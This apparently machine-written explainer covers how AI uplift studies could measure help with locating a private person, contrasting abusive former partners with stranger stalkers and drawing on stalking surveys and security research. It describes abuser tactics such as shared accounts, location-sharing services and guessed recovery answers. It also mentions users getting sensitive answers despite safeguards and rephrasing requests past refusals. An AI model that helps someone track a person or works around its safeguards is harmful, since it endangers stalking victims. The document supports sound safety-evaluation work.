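# Intimate-partner abusers and stranger stalkers as participant profiles in AI uplift studies

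## What is an uplift study, and why does it matter who takes part?

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than comparable people do it without one. Researchers run such studies on ordinary work, such as programming or legal drafting, and on harmful tasks, where they want to know whether an AI model would make an attack easier for someone who intends one. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running such studies. Of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed, seven dealt at least partly with misuse by an attacker, and biology was the most common subject.

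The harmful task is locating or tracking a private person. Two kinds of people do this, and they begin with very different knowledge of the target. An intimate-partner abuser is a current or former partner who monitors, tracks or harasses the target. A stranger stalker had no personal relationship with the target before the stalking began. A study could report large uplift or almost none, depending on which of the two its participants resembled.

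### How such a study works

Researchers studying a harmful task cannot recruit the people they are worried about, so they recruit consenting stand-ins who take the role of an abuser or stalker. They randomly assign each participant to one of two groups, called arms. Participants in the AI arm may use the AI system, while those in the control arm work without it, usually with ordinary internet access because they would have used a search engine anyway. Everyone gets the same task, time limit and scoring rule, all fixed in advance. At the end, the researchers compare the two arms. Because the arms differ only by chance and in access to the AI, a gap too large to be explained by chance is evidence that the AI caused it.

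One uplift study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them all four hours of training in using AI chatbots. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 to an AI arm and 76 to a control arm. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Both arms could search the web and watch instructional videos, but the researchers blocked AI models for the control arm, on the study laptops and on the network. Assessors judged success without knowing which arm a participant was in. Twenty-five people quit or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not finishing. Excluding them would have undermined the random assignment, because the people who give up in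 one arm may differ from those who give up in the other.

It is hard to keep the control group in an uplift study from using AI. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a patient in a drug trial who does not get the drug probably cannot obtain it elsewhere, whereas a chatbot is easy to reach. In the biology trial, four of the 76 control participants admitted in an exit survey to occasional AI use, though leaving them out changed no conclusion. Preventing AI use would be harder in a study of online searching, since the whole task happens in a browser. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting AI safety tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out that search engines now contain AI, so even "internet only" needs careful definition.

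The word "uplift" suggests an improvement, but the measured effect can be zero or negative. In the biology trial, 5.2% of the AI arm finished the three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with 6.6% of the control arm, a difference well within chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes 33 guidelines for these experiments, avoids "uplift" as a main label for this reason. The term is too well established to drop, so here it means the difference in task performance between people who have AI and comparable people who do not, whether that difference is positive, negative or zero.

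### Three ways to state the result

Suppose 200 volunteers each get two hours to work out which town a consenting person now lives in. In the control arm, 50 of 100 people name the right town, and in the AI arm, 70 of 100 do.

The difference in success rates is 70 minus 50, or 20 percentage points, which means AI produces 20 extra successes per hundred searchers. The ratio of success rates is 70 divided by 50, or 1.4. These two figures can give very different impressions when success is rare. For example, a rise from 1% to 3% triples the rate but adds only two successes per hundred. Readers therefore need to know the baseline success, which is the share of the control arm that completes the task, to interpret either figure.

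Time to success is harder to summarize, because some people never succeed. Say the successful searchers took 60 minutes on average without AI and 50 minutes with it. The ten-minute difference leaves out everyone who failed, and the AI arm's successes may include slow searchers who would have failed without AI. One remedy is to count every failure as the full two hours. The control arm then averages (50 × 60 + 50 × 120) / 100 = 90 minutes and the AI arm (70 × 50 + 30 × 120) / 100 = 71 minutes, so AI saves 19 minutes. For a person who has just left a violent home, how long a search takes may matter as much as whether it succeeds.

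The measures can also disagree about how solid a result is. On one task in the biology trial, growing cells in culture, Hong and colleagues recorded success in 68.8% of the AI arm and 55.3% of the control arm. That is 13.5 points, or a ratio of 1.25, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6 times in 100. The AI arm also got there about six days sooner, which chance would produce about 2 times in 100. With several tasks and several measures in play, neither figure deserves much weight alone. (Participants also worked on several tasks in parallel, so the researchers treat the time saved as a sign of general efficiency rather than speed on that one task.)

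### What the AI can do alone, and what it refuses to do

People often cite two other numbers when they talk about uplift. One is the success rate of an AI agent, a model that carries out a task by itself, running searches and choosing its next step. If an agent finds the right town from a name in 60% of attempts, that rate measures the software's performance. It doesn't show how much a person would gain, because the test involves no human searcher and no control arm.

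In practice, a model's score when working alone can differ from the score people get when using it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems and estimated that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. Yet the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The study was small (57 people, ten of whom alternated between the two conditions on a fixed schedule instead of a random one), and the plausible range for the ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, the pattern is consistent with older work. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) put 396 multiple-choice questions to people alone, to two models alone, and to people chatting with a model. The stronger model scored 25 points higher than the weaker one when each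 worked alone, but the gap shrank to less than 10 when people were using them. Those models are long out of date, but there is no obvious reason why newer ones would make all users equally good at using them.

In an essay published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, one of the people who ran the biology trial writes that such a trial measures the model's maximum capability combined with the participants' ability to use it. For instance, about 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong in the lab.

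In the biology studies, this gap mostly means that people get less out of a model than it could provide. When the task is finding a person, someone using a model could also do better than an agent working alone. A former partner can tell the assistant things that no agent starting from a name would find, so an agent's score is not an upper limit on what an assisted partner could do.

A refusal rate measures how often a model declines requests, while uplift is measured by the tasks people complete. Someone who is refused can rephrase, try another model or go back to the search engine, and someone who gets an answer may still find it useless. Two biology studies come close to illustrating these cases. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Hong and colleagues used models with the safety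 classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off, and still found no significant uplift on the main outcome.

Results are hard to interpret when they don't distinguish a model's inability to help from its refusal to help. When Zhang and colleagues tested models alone on one long virology problem, they scored each refusal as zero, so a low score could mean either. McCaslin and colleagues list this among the common faults of published safety tests. A study of people-finding also has to make this distinction, because rephrasing a request may later get past a safeguard that works today, but it won't give the model an ability it lacks.

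### Two searchers

Mark is the first of two invented men. His girlfriend moved out three weeks ago and has not told him where she went. He knows who she works for, what street her sister lives on, which days she visits her mother and the names of most of her friends. An old tablet in his kitchen is still signed in to an account the couple shared. He can use a printer but struggles with anything more technical.

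Paul saw a woman give a reading in a bookshop and has never spoken to her. He knows her first name and has a blurred photograph of her. He manages databases for a living and is patient with search engines.

It would be natural to say that Mark is better placed than Paul, but that runs together four things which a study has to keep separate:

- **Relationship** is who the searcher is to the target, here a former partner or a stranger.
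- **Prior knowledge** is the facts about the target that the searcher holds before the search begins.
- **Access** is control of, or a login to, the target's devices, accounts or home.
- **Skill** is ability in online searching, in security techniques or in using AI, and a study should measure each of those separately.

Knowledge and access are the easiest to confuse. Mark knows the sister's street, which is knowledge. Having the tablet gives him access, because he can read what appears on it without any particular knowledge or skill. If his ex-girlfriend signs the tablet out of the account, he loses that access but still knows everything he knew before.

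An abuser's or stalker's relationship to the target doesn't determine their technical skill, access or knowledge of the target. Many abusers seem to have little technical skill, but some are network engineers. A husband who left ten years ago may have no access and outdated knowledge. A stranger who has read everything a woman posted for two years may know her week better than her husband does. A person's skill can also vary between tools. Paul may be excellent with search engines but never have opened a chatbot. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone completely new to AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

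AI probably affects these ingredients differently. It can explain a technical step to Mark and help Paul gather scattered facts, but it cannot give Paul the tablet. This is an inference, because nobody appears to have published a trial that compares the two groups directly. In such a trial, researchers could vary participants' knowledge by changing the starting facts (the information about the target that a participant receives at the outset). They could not assign years of searching experience in the same way, so they would have to recruit for it or at least measure it.

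### What an average hides

Go back to the 200 volunteers and the 20-point result. Suppose that half of each arm had received facts like Mark's and the other half facts like Paul's, and that the successes fell out like this:

| Starting facts | Control arm | AI arm | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's | 10% | 48% | 38 points | 4.8 |
| A partner's | 90% | 92% | 2 points | 1.02 |
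| Everyone together | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 1.4 |

The average describes neither group, and it depends on who is recruited. With the same AI system and task, the difference would have been about 31 points if four in five volunteers had received a stranger's facts, and about 9 points if one in five had.

The number for partners is small because nine in ten of them succeeded without any AI, which left little room for improvement (the ceiling effect). It does not mean that partners are harmless. AI also might not always help strangers more. If the task depended on a difficult technical step inside a shared account, AI might help an unskilled partner a great deal and do nothing for a stranger with no login.

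Random assignment makes the two arms of an uplift study resemble each other, but it does not make the participants resemble the people the study is about. Whether they do depends on which participant profiles the researchers choose. Each profile is a combination of relationship, prior knowledge, access and skill that defines a group to sample. The choice of profiles affects what the study measures, just as the choice of task does.

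There is some evidence on the other side. Hong and colleagues checked whether the effect of AI on the cell-culture task varied with reasoning ability, biology experience or earlier use of AI, and found no sign that it did. But they had deliberately recruited novices, 81% of whom were undergraduates, and they could run the check on only one task. Results from such a narrow sample are weak evidence about people as different as Mark and Paul. Testing whether an effect differs between groups also requires a large sample, roughly four times the size needed to detect the effect itself, according to the 2026 guidelines.

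No recruitment plan will fully solve the problem. Researchers cannot enrol terrorists, to use McCaslin and colleagues' example, so they have to decide which of terrorists' characteristics matter most and recruit people who share those. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls a truly representative sample "probably impossible" for its kind of study and recommends recording as much about each participant as ethics review allows. In a study of people-finding, that record would have to cover what each participant knew, what they could log in to and what they were able to do, because age and education would not distinguish Mark from Paul.

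*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also offers a template for stating results. A claim should name the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison group and the study period, and then say that any wider claim needs more evidence. Under this template, the invented result would have to disclose that half the volunteers received a former partner's knowledge and the other half received a first name and a photograph. Most readers would then ask for separate results for each group.

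## Who stalks, and what do they know and control at the start?

Researchers who want separate results for partners and strangers have to decide who belongs in each group and what its members should know at the start. Official surveys help assign stalkers to groups, because interviewers ask victims who stalked them. The surveys also record what the stalker did, but almost nothing about what the stalker knew beforehand or could log in to. The best evidence on that comes from interviews with survivors and the people who help them.

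### What the official surveys count

Two American agencies count stalking, and they define it differently. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveyed 15,152 women and 12,419 men by telephone in 2016 and 2017. *The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (Smith, Basile and Kresnow, 2022) counted someone as a victim if the same person had used an unwanted tactic on them more than once, such as following them, calling them or tracking their location. The victim must also have felt afraid, threatened or concerned for someone's safety, or been threatened with physical harm.

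The Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the US Justice Department, adds stalking questions to its national crime survey. About 105,000 people aged 16 or over answered them in 2019, and the Office on Violence Against Women (2022) sent the results to Congress. This survey, too, requires repeated behaviour, which can be the same act done twice or two different acts. The behaviour must also have caused fear or substantial emotional distress, or be something that would frighten a reasonable person.

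The Crime Survey for England and Wales defines stalking as two or more incidents that cause distress, fear or alarm, such as threatening messages or someone loitering outside the victim's home (Office for National Statistics, 2024).

The table gives the share of each survey's past-year victims who had each kind of stalker.

| Survey | Partner or ex-partner | Acquaintance | Family member | Stranger |
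|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, women, 2016/2017 | 35.5% | 37.2% | 9.7% | 14.8% |
| Smith and colleagues, men, 2016/2017 | 29.9% | 35.4% | 8.2% | 19.9% |
| Office on Violence Against Women, both sexes, 2019 | 24.8% | 37.6% | 4.8% | 18.1% |
| ONS, both sexes, year to March 2024 | 21% | no separate figure | 9% | no separate figure |

The rows do not add up to 100% because some victims had more than one stalker and both American surveys have further categories. In England and Wales, 28% of victims were stalked by a partner or relative. The other 72% were stalked by people ranging from colleagues to complete strangers.

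The national totals are less certain than these shares. In the CDC survey, 6.9% of women reported being stalked in the previous year, compared with 1.8% in the justice survey. The surveys differ in definitions, years and methods, and the CDC survey had a response rate of only 7.6%. In both, however, acquaintances were the most common stalkers, followed by partners, with strangers well behind.

The share of victims stalked by a partner or ex-partner also depends on the period measured. Among female victims in the CDC survey, it was 43.4% over a lifetime and 35.5% in the past year. The gap looks wider in England and Wales. According to the Jersey Evening Post's *Experiences of stalking*, 14.4% of people there have been stalked at some time and 5.2% have been stalked by a partner or ex-partner, which is 36% of victims, compared with 21% for the past year. Part of the gap arises because someone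 who has had several stalkers over a lifetime counts toward the partner figure if any one of them was a partner.

CDC repeated its survey in 2023 and 2024, but the newer results do not yet replace these breakdowns. VAWnet's *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (2025) reports that 22.5% of women and 9.7% of men have experienced stalking. For stalking by an intimate partner, Zhang Kudon, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey*, report 12.2% of women and 4.2% of men. Dividing the partner figures by the overall figures suggests that about 54% of female victims and 43% of male victims have been stalked by a partner. These shares are not good evidence of a rise, because the survey changed its methods and some of its questions, and Zhang Kudon and colleagues warn against comparing it with earlier rounds. CDC's public information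 page, *Stalking*, still cites the 2016/2017 report on who the perpetrators are.

Figures for England and Wales have the same problem. UA.News' *9.6% of adults in England and Wales experienced domestic abuse*, a summary of a Guardian article, reports that 3.9% of adults, or 1.9 million people, experienced stalking in the year to March 2026. The survey used new questions, so nobody can say how much of the increase from 1.5 million two years earlier is real.

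### The people in between

Partners and strangers together account for 43% of victims in the justice survey, so a split into these two groups leaves out the majority. The largest single group is acquaintances, made up of friends and former friends (7.2% of all victims), housemates and neighbours (8.4%), people from work or school, including customers and patients (9.4%), and a remaining group of in-laws and friends of friends (12.6%).

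Neighbours, colleagues and housemates each start with different knowledge and access, so they can't be placed on a single scale between Mark, the former boyfriend with the shared tablet, and Paul, who saw a woman read in a bookshop. A neighbour knows the address, the car and when the lights go off, perhaps without knowing a surname. A colleague knows the full name and the working hours but may never have seen the street. A housemate can pick up the target's phone while she is in the shower, so his access is closer to a husband's than to a colleague's, even if the two of them barely talk.

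The CDC has a separate "brief encounter" category, which earlier rounds of its survey counted under acquaintances. It covers someone met at a party or online, someone known by sight, a taxi driver, or a service provider. A taxi driver who has taken a woman home knows where she lives and possibly nothing else about her. If he starts to stalk her, he still counts as a stranger, although he already knows the one fact that a study might ask its participants to find.

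The term "partner" is also broad. In the 2023/2024 survey, Zhang Kudon and colleagues define intimate partners to include anyone the respondent dated, was seeing or "hooked up" with. A man who spent one night with a woman may therefore count as her partner but know less about her than her neighbour does.

All these labels also come from the victim. The woman in the bookshop would call Paul a stranger if she became aware of him, however much he had learned about her. In the justice survey, 13.9% of victims could not identify their relationship to the stalker. The figure rises to 26.0% among those whose stalker used only technology, meaning calls, messages, online posts, monitoring or electronic tracking. It would be a mistake to count these unidentified stalkers as strangers, since an anonymous account may belong to a former husband.

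Statistics on "online stalking" require similar care because nearly identical labels give opposite impressions of the typical offender. Using the Crime Survey for England and Wales, Janickyj (2026) found that 69% of victims of "cyber-enabled" stalking had a domestic stalker, compared with 32% of victims of "cyberstalking".

The one clear difference in method in the justice survey is that partners more often combine technology with what the survey calls traditional stalking, which means following, waiting, turning up, breaking in, leaving things or pestering friends for information. Working back from the survey's percentages, about two in three victims of a partner experienced both kinds, compared with about one in three victims of a stranger. A study that tests only what people can find through a browser would therefore miss part of what most stalking partners do.

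### Sorting by relationship and by motive

Clinicians and police classify stalkers mainly to judge who is dangerous and what might stop them. The forensic psychiatrist Paul Mullen and colleagues published the best-known scheme in 1999 after studying stalkers referred to their clinic in Australia. It sorts stalkers mainly by motive and context. The rejected stalker pursues someone after a relationship ends, wanting reconciliation, revenge or both. The intimacy seeker wants a loving relationship with someone who may hardly know them, while the incompetent suitor wants a date but seeks it in a way that frightens people. The resentful stalker wants to scare someone over a grievance. The predatory stalker watches someone to prepare for an attack, usually a sexual one.

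Kris Mohandie and colleagues proposed a different scheme in 2006, the RECON typology (for "relationship and context"). It first divides stalkers by whether they had a prior relationship with the target. It then splits those who did into intimates and acquaintances, and the rest into pursuers of public figures and pursuers of private people. They tested it on North American case files, largely from police, prosecutors and corporate security, and found that intimates were violent most often and pursuers of public figures least often. Cases that reach such files are probably worse than average, so the ranking is more reliable than any exact rate of violence.

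RECON is more useful than Mullen's typology for recruiting participants to an uplift study, because prior relationship is a rough guide to knowledge and access. Paul is a "private stranger" under RECON. Mullen's categories of motive are more relevant to the task. A predatory stalker wants to learn a victim's location and routine without being noticed. An incompetent suitor might be satisfied with a phone number, and a rejected husband may already know where his wife lives and want to find out whom she is seeing. A study that scores only whether participants find an address fits some of these people much better than others. Neither scheme sorts stalkers by technical skill.

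### What abusers do with phones and accounts

The most detailed account of how abusive partners use technology is *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), by Freed, Palmer and colleagues. It draws on 89 people, 39 survivors of abuse and 50 professionals, reached through New York City's five Family Justice Centers, where survivors can get legal, housing and other help. The survivors spoke in 11 focus groups, held in English or Spanish and lasting 60 to 90 minutes each. The professionals, whom the researchers interviewed individually, were 18 case workers, 14 social workers, 11 lawyers and paralegals, and seven police officers. From about 1,000 pages of transcripts, the researchers identified 27 kinds of attack and sorted them into four groups.

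Their counts generally show how many participants raised a subject, so a police officer who has seen a hundred cases counts once, the same as a survivor describing her own marriage. The counts indicate what comes up often in this setting, but they are not rates.

Some abusers could attack because they owned the victim's devices or accounts. Twenty participants described abusers who had bought the victim's phone, and 27 described abusers who controlled the victim's accounts, often because the couple shared a family phone plan. In at least ten cases, the abuser had given a device to the couple's child and so kept digital access to the other parent's home. The researchers also heard 47 reports of abusers tracking a victim's location through services meant for finding lost phones, checking on children or meeting friends.

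Abusers also got into devices and accounts they did not own. Twenty-eight participants said victims had shared passwords as proof of trust while the relationship was still good, or had given them up later under pressure. Sixteen described abusers going through a phone while its owner was not looking. Another 26 spoke of "hacking", which usually meant that the abuser knew enough about the victim to guess a password or answer the security questions.

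The remaining two groups of attacks need no access. Forty-nine participants mentioned harassment on social media. At least 18 mentioned fake accounts and 12 mentioned third parties, typically a new girlfriend who had heard only the abuser's version. Twenty-eight described abusers exposing private information to humiliate someone, very often intimate images. These attacks depend on prior knowledge, although they do not locate anyone. One lawyer, for example, described threats in a private code that an outsider would read as harmless.

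Freed and colleagues conclude that an average computer user could carry out most of this. The more advanced tools some abusers used, such as spyware or tracking devices, were ready-made products that required little skill.

### Why ordinary security does not stop them

Freed and colleagues call the attacker in many of these cases a UI-bound adversary. The UI, or user interface, is a product's screens and buttons. This attacker is already logged in and does only what the interface allows, without exploiting software flaws or gaining special privileges. Mark with the old tablet is an example.

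An abusive partner is hard to keep out because the usual defences are designed to stop outsiders. A husband may know his wife's password or be able to demand it, and he can probably answer recovery questions about things like her first pet. Two-factor authentication, in which the user also enters a code sent to a phone, can even help the abuser. One case manager described a woman who could not recover her account because the codes went to a number her abuser held. Malware scanners won't detect an abuser who hasn't installed anything. A social media company that looks for automated fake accounts will have trouble detecting one that a real person runs by hand.

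Hutchings argues in *Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox* (2026) that the attacker in an abusive home is often the account holder, bill payer and administrator, with authority over everyone else's settings. An administrator can do more than someone who logs in with the victim's password and has only the victim's access, and the victim may have no way to remove him. Hutchings also points out that software cannot distinguish a parent checking that a child has reached school from a man checking on his wife, because the technical actions are identical. Developers therefore cannot prevent the abuse by patching the software without also breaking the feature.

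Hutchings's short argumentative essay contains no new data. She cites Freed and colleagues for the claim that abusers do not need sophisticated attacks, so the two works should not count as independent evidence for it. Her own contribution is the point about authority, which affects measurement. If a shared account already displays the target's location, a study of people who have that account will have a ceiling effect. The interesting participants would be people who have the account but don't realise what it can show them.

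### Is the abuser really unskilled?

The common summary that partners are unsophisticated but knowledgeable reasonably describes the attacks that survivors and case workers report, but it is much less certain that it describes the people who carry them out.

A simple attack reveals little about the attacker's ability. A network engineer who knows his wife's password has no reason to try anything more complicated than typing it in. If Freed and colleagues had recruited only victims of engineers, their list of attacks might have looked quite similar.

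Victims can also report only what they notice. Fifteen participants suspected that an abuser had put spyware on a device, but the researchers heard of only three confirmed cases. Nobody could name the software, and nobody had used antivirus or similar tools to look for it. Some suspicions may be wrong, since an abuser who seems to know everything may just be reading a shared account. But spyware that works well arouses no suspicion, so its victims never mention it to an interviewer. Victims' suspicions can therefore overcount spyware or undercount it, and it is impossible to tell from these interviews which error is larger.

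The sample is also narrow. All the survivors were women who had sought help in one city, 33 of the 39 had children, and only one still lived with the abuser. Many had been married to him. These are the relationships in which a partner would know and own the most. The sample probably excludes people who dated for two months and anyone whose abuser was so discreet that she never sought help.

Abusers can also get technical help from others. *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Emily Tseng and colleagues, 2020) examined public online forums, several of them about infidelity, where people discussed how to monitor a partner. Posters who lacked technical knowledge asked for it, and other members recommended tools and tactics. Some members suggested hiring a private investigator, and others told the poster to stop. Because would-be abusers describe their own plans, forum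 posts can reveal surveillance that victims don't notice. But people who already know how to do something don't need to ask, so the posts are a biased sample. Posters may also exaggerate or lie.

The forums are part of what people can do without AI, so they belong in the baseline for measuring uplift. Mark can achieve more than his own ability allows if strangers will coach him for free. Compared with that coaching, an AI assistant might mainly offer speed and privacy. If a useful forum reply normally takes a day, a two-hour experiment would exaggerate the AI's advantage because the control arm would finish before the reply arrived.

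Hutchings starts from a standard assumption in modern crime control, that anyone can become an offender and that much depends on circumstances, including what technology a person can access and who is influencing them. This suggests a better way to think about skill than asking what abusers are like. On this view, "the typical abuser" is a poor basis for recruitment, and a study should also record whom each participant can ask for help.

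### What changes after separation

Most partners who stalk are former partners. In the justice survey, 19.0% of victims named an ex-partner and 5.8% a current one. Terminology may explain some of the difference, because the same monitoring within a relationship is often called partner violence or control. The stalker's task changes when the couple splits up. A man who lives with a woman knows her address, and if he tracks her, he does so to find out where she is during the day. After she leaves, he may not know where she lives.

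An abusive ex-partner often still knows where the victim lives. SPARC's *General Stalking Infographic* (2022), from an American centre that trains people who respond to stalking, reports that one in seven stalking victims relocates. In the review of prosecutions covered by Police Professional's *Stalking analysis reveals domestic abuse link*, every ex-partner offender had physically stalked the victim at her home or workplace. Finding the new address of someone who has fled, the task people tend to imagine for an uplift study, therefore matches a minority of cases. Those cases are still important. Hutchings writes that the end of a relationship is often the most dangerous time for a survivor, and people who move house to get away from someone presumably have good reason to.

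An abuser can keep access to a survivor's devices and accounts after they separate. Professionals in New York told Freed and colleagues that one of the first things they advise is a new phone that the abuser does not own, but many survivors cannot afford one. A child may carry a phone that the abuser bought, and a custody arrangement may prevent the other parent from taking it away. Hutchings notes that an administrator keeps his permissions by default even after he loses physical access to the device, so a phone, a car, a pair of earbuds or an online account can reveal the survivor's new address without anyone intending it. At least seven of the New York survivors said the abuser got into whatever new accounts they opened.

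Cutting off an abuser's access can also be dangerous. Freed and colleagues found that digital harassment often began or grew worse once the abuser lost physical contact, and they warn that removing spyware can provoke more severe violence. Many survivors therefore move slowly or leave some access in place, so a former partner may keep a login for longer than a security expert would expect.

An abuser's knowledge of his victim lasts longer than his access to her accounts, though some of it goes out of date. About 24% of victims in the justice survey had changed their day-to-day activities because of the stalking, and 27% had changed personal information. Knowing that a woman swims on Tuesdays is of little use once she stops. Her relationships are much harder to change, and she will probably keep the same close family and most of the same friends. Freed and colleagues describe abusers who saved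 a victim's contacts so that they could reach her friends and family if she changed her number, and others who watched the pages of mutual friends after she had blocked them. The friends often didn't know they were helping. In the justice survey, 42% of all victims of traditional stalking said the stalker had harassed or repeatedly questioned friends or family for information.

Three weeks after the break-up, nearly all of this still works for Mark. In five years the tablet will be gone and half of his facts will be wrong, and he won't know which half. Researchers who give stand-ins "a former partner's knowledge" have to decide how long ago the couple separated, and should include some facts that are no longer true.

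### Where a stranger starts

There is much less evidence about what strangers know at the start. The surveys record stranger stalkers and what they did, but no study on the scale of the New York interviews seems to describe how they use technology. The justice survey does show that strangers don't stalk mainly online. Strangers stalked 30% of victims who experienced only traditional stalking, 19% of those who experienced only stalking with technology, and 12% of those who experienced both.

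So only some strangers begin with a name and a search engine. A man who follows a woman home from a railway station knows her address but not her name. Someone who watches her videos every evening knows her voice, her kitchen and her username, but perhaps not which country she lives in. These two and Paul would each need to find out something different, and the task "locate this person" would be trivial for the man who already has her address. An experiment that gives every stranger the same name and photograph to start from therefore tests only one kind of stranger.

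Stranger stalkers usually lack the access and knowledge that come from having shared a life with the target. They have no family phone plan or old shared tablet, can't answer her security questions, and have no mutual friends who might mention where she has moved. Being a stranger does give them one advantage, because the target may not know she has anything to hide. A woman who leaves a violent husband can warn her employer about him and change her passwords, but she can't take those precautions against a man she has never noticed.

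Patience can make up for some of the difference in knowledge, and an AI system that can assemble a profile from a name might too. Paul would still have to get access by breaking into an account or a home, or by tricking someone into letting him in, and his experience with databases may be of little use for that.

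## How much does knowing the target help without AI?

The closest evidence on how a former partner would compare with a stranger comes from security research on logins and phone locks, which have to keep out friends and relatives as well as strangers. Participants in these studies guessed answers or opened phones, and none looked for an address. The results still give a rough idea of how much of an advantage someone close to the target has without AI. They also help separate the advantage of knowing about the target from that of being physically near the target's phone.

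### Guessing the answers to security questions

In the 2000s, someone who forgot an email password could often reset it by answering a personal question, such as the name of a first pet. Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009), in *It's no secret*, tested the questions that AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were using. Participants answered the questions for themselves, and the researchers then asked people who knew them to guess the answers. The researchers classed each pair as trusted or untrusted by whether the participant said they would share their webmail password with the person guessing.

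| Who answers | Share of answers right |
|---|---|
| A stranger trying the most popular answers, five attempts | 13% |
| A stranger facing questions the user wrote, five attempts | 15% |
| An acquaintance the user would not trust with the password | 17% |
| An acquaintance the user would trust, Hotmail's questions only | 28% |
| The user, six months later | about 80% |

CIO's *Study*, a news report on the work, supplies the figures for trusted acquaintances and for questions that users wrote themselves.

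The untrusted acquaintances did only four percentage points better than a stranger guessing from a list of common answers. That probably understates their advantage, because many participants lived in the same area and gave similar answers, which made the list unusually effective. Part of the 11-point gap between trusted and untrusted acquaintances may come from the questions rather than from closeness, since the higher figure covers Hotmail alone. The samples were also small. The whole study involved 130 people, according to Memex 1.1's *Are Your “Secret Questions” Too Easily Answered?*, and Science 2.0 reports that the untrusted result came from the acquaintances of just 32 webmail users.

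These are percentages of answers, but baseline success in an uplift study is the percentage of people who succeed. If each acquaintance was asked several questions, more than 17% of the acquaintances may have got at least one right, and one right answer might be enough to open a real account.

Trust is also a poor measure of knowledge. Mark's former girlfriend would no longer give him her password, so this experiment would have grouped him with untrusted acquaintances such as her coworkers, even though he probably knows the name of her first pet. A study of abusers would have to sort pairs by what the guesser knows, or at least by how close the two people once were.

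The guessers did not need anyone's phone or laptop, so their whole advantage came from what they knew about the target. Outside the experiment, a guesser with the right answer could have reset the password and gotten into the account.

A target can remove some of this advantage by giving false answers to security questions. *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* analysed a large set of real answers from Google accounts and surveyed users. It found that many people gave false answers to make them harder to guess, but chose such predictable ones that the answers as a whole became easier to guess. This helps a stranger who tries common answers. A husband who knows the pet's real name gains nothing from it if his wife typed something else, although he may know her well enough to guess her false answer.

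### Naming the user's friends

Around 2011, Facebook introduced a login test based on friends' faces. The user saw a series of photographs, typically three, and picked each highlighted person's name from a list. Facebook used the test when someone tried to log in from abroad, on the theory that a thief in another country would not recognise the user's friends.

In *Social Authentication*, Kim, Tang and Anderson asked how well the test would hold up against someone the user knows. A Light Blue Touchpaper post about the work, *Social authentication* (2012), points out that most people want privacy mainly from those close to them. It gives the example of a partner who discovers an affair, becomes an ex and could then do serious damage to the account.

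The researchers' calculation depends on shared friends. Suppose the target has *n* friends, the attacker knows *m* of them, and the test shows *k* different friends chosen at random. The attacker passes only if he knows every one of them. Leaving aside lucky guesses and faces he fails to recognise, his chance is

*m/n* × (*m* − 1)/(*n* − 1) × … × (*m* − *k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* + 1).

If a woman has 100 friends and the test uses three photographs, a former boyfriend who knows 60 of her friends passes 21% of the time, and a colleague who knows 20 of them passes 0.7% of the time. The boyfriend knows three times as many of her friends as the colleague but is 30 times as likely to pass. Differences in knowledge multiply when a task requires several facts at once. Finding a person may work the same way if the searcher has to combine several clues, but not if one good clue is enough.

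Kim and colleagues ran the calculation on seven Facebook networks, four university and three regional, each with about 10,000 to 117,000 users. For each user, they looked for the best-placed attacker among the people who shared a friend with that user, so the results describe the most dangerous insider rather than a typical one. In most of the networks, users whose friends also knew one another were clearly more exposed.

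Choosing the photographs from separate circles, such as family, school and work, made the test much harder to pass. Three photographs chosen this way gave about as much protection as ten chosen at random. The protection would probably be weaker against a long-term partner, who may have met people from all of those circles.

No one took the test in this study. The researchers assumed that an attacker recognises 99% of the friends he shares with the target, and they acknowledge that they still needed to check such assumptions on real users. Like the security questions, the test measures only knowledge, because the attacker never has to touch the target's devices.

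A stranger could also use software to make up for not knowing the target's friends. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which face-recognition software reached about 65% accuracy on Facebook photographs of 500 users, and note that many people left their photographs public. *All Your Face Are Belong to Us* later looked beyond the user's social circle and showed how any attacker could obtain the information needed to pass the test. The former boyfriend's advantage on this test therefore depended on how hard it was for software to collect and match the same faces. He would keep more of his advantage on facts that nobody had posted.

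### Opening someone else's phone

Someone who wants to read another person's phone usually has to pick it up. Konstantin Beznosov, who has studied phone snooping for years, told Motherboard that friends, relatives, roommates and coworkers have more chances to do that.

Surveys give very different estimates of how many people do this. *Vulnerability & Blame* (Marques, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2019) reports that 9% of participants in *Know your enemy* (Ildar Muslukhov and colleagues, 2013) said they had used someone else's phone without permission to look at its data. People have good reason to deny this, so asking them directly probably gives too low a number.

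Marques, Muslukhov and colleagues (2016), in *Snooping on Mobile Phones*, used a list experiment, which lets people report embarrassing behavior without individually admitting to it. Researchers usually split respondents randomly into two groups. One group sees a short list of harmless statements, and each person reports only how many are true of them. The other group sees the same list plus the sensitive statement, which here would be about looking through someone's phone without permission. If the first group averaged 2.00 true statements and the second 2.31, the researchers would estimate that the sensitive statement was true of about 31% of people.

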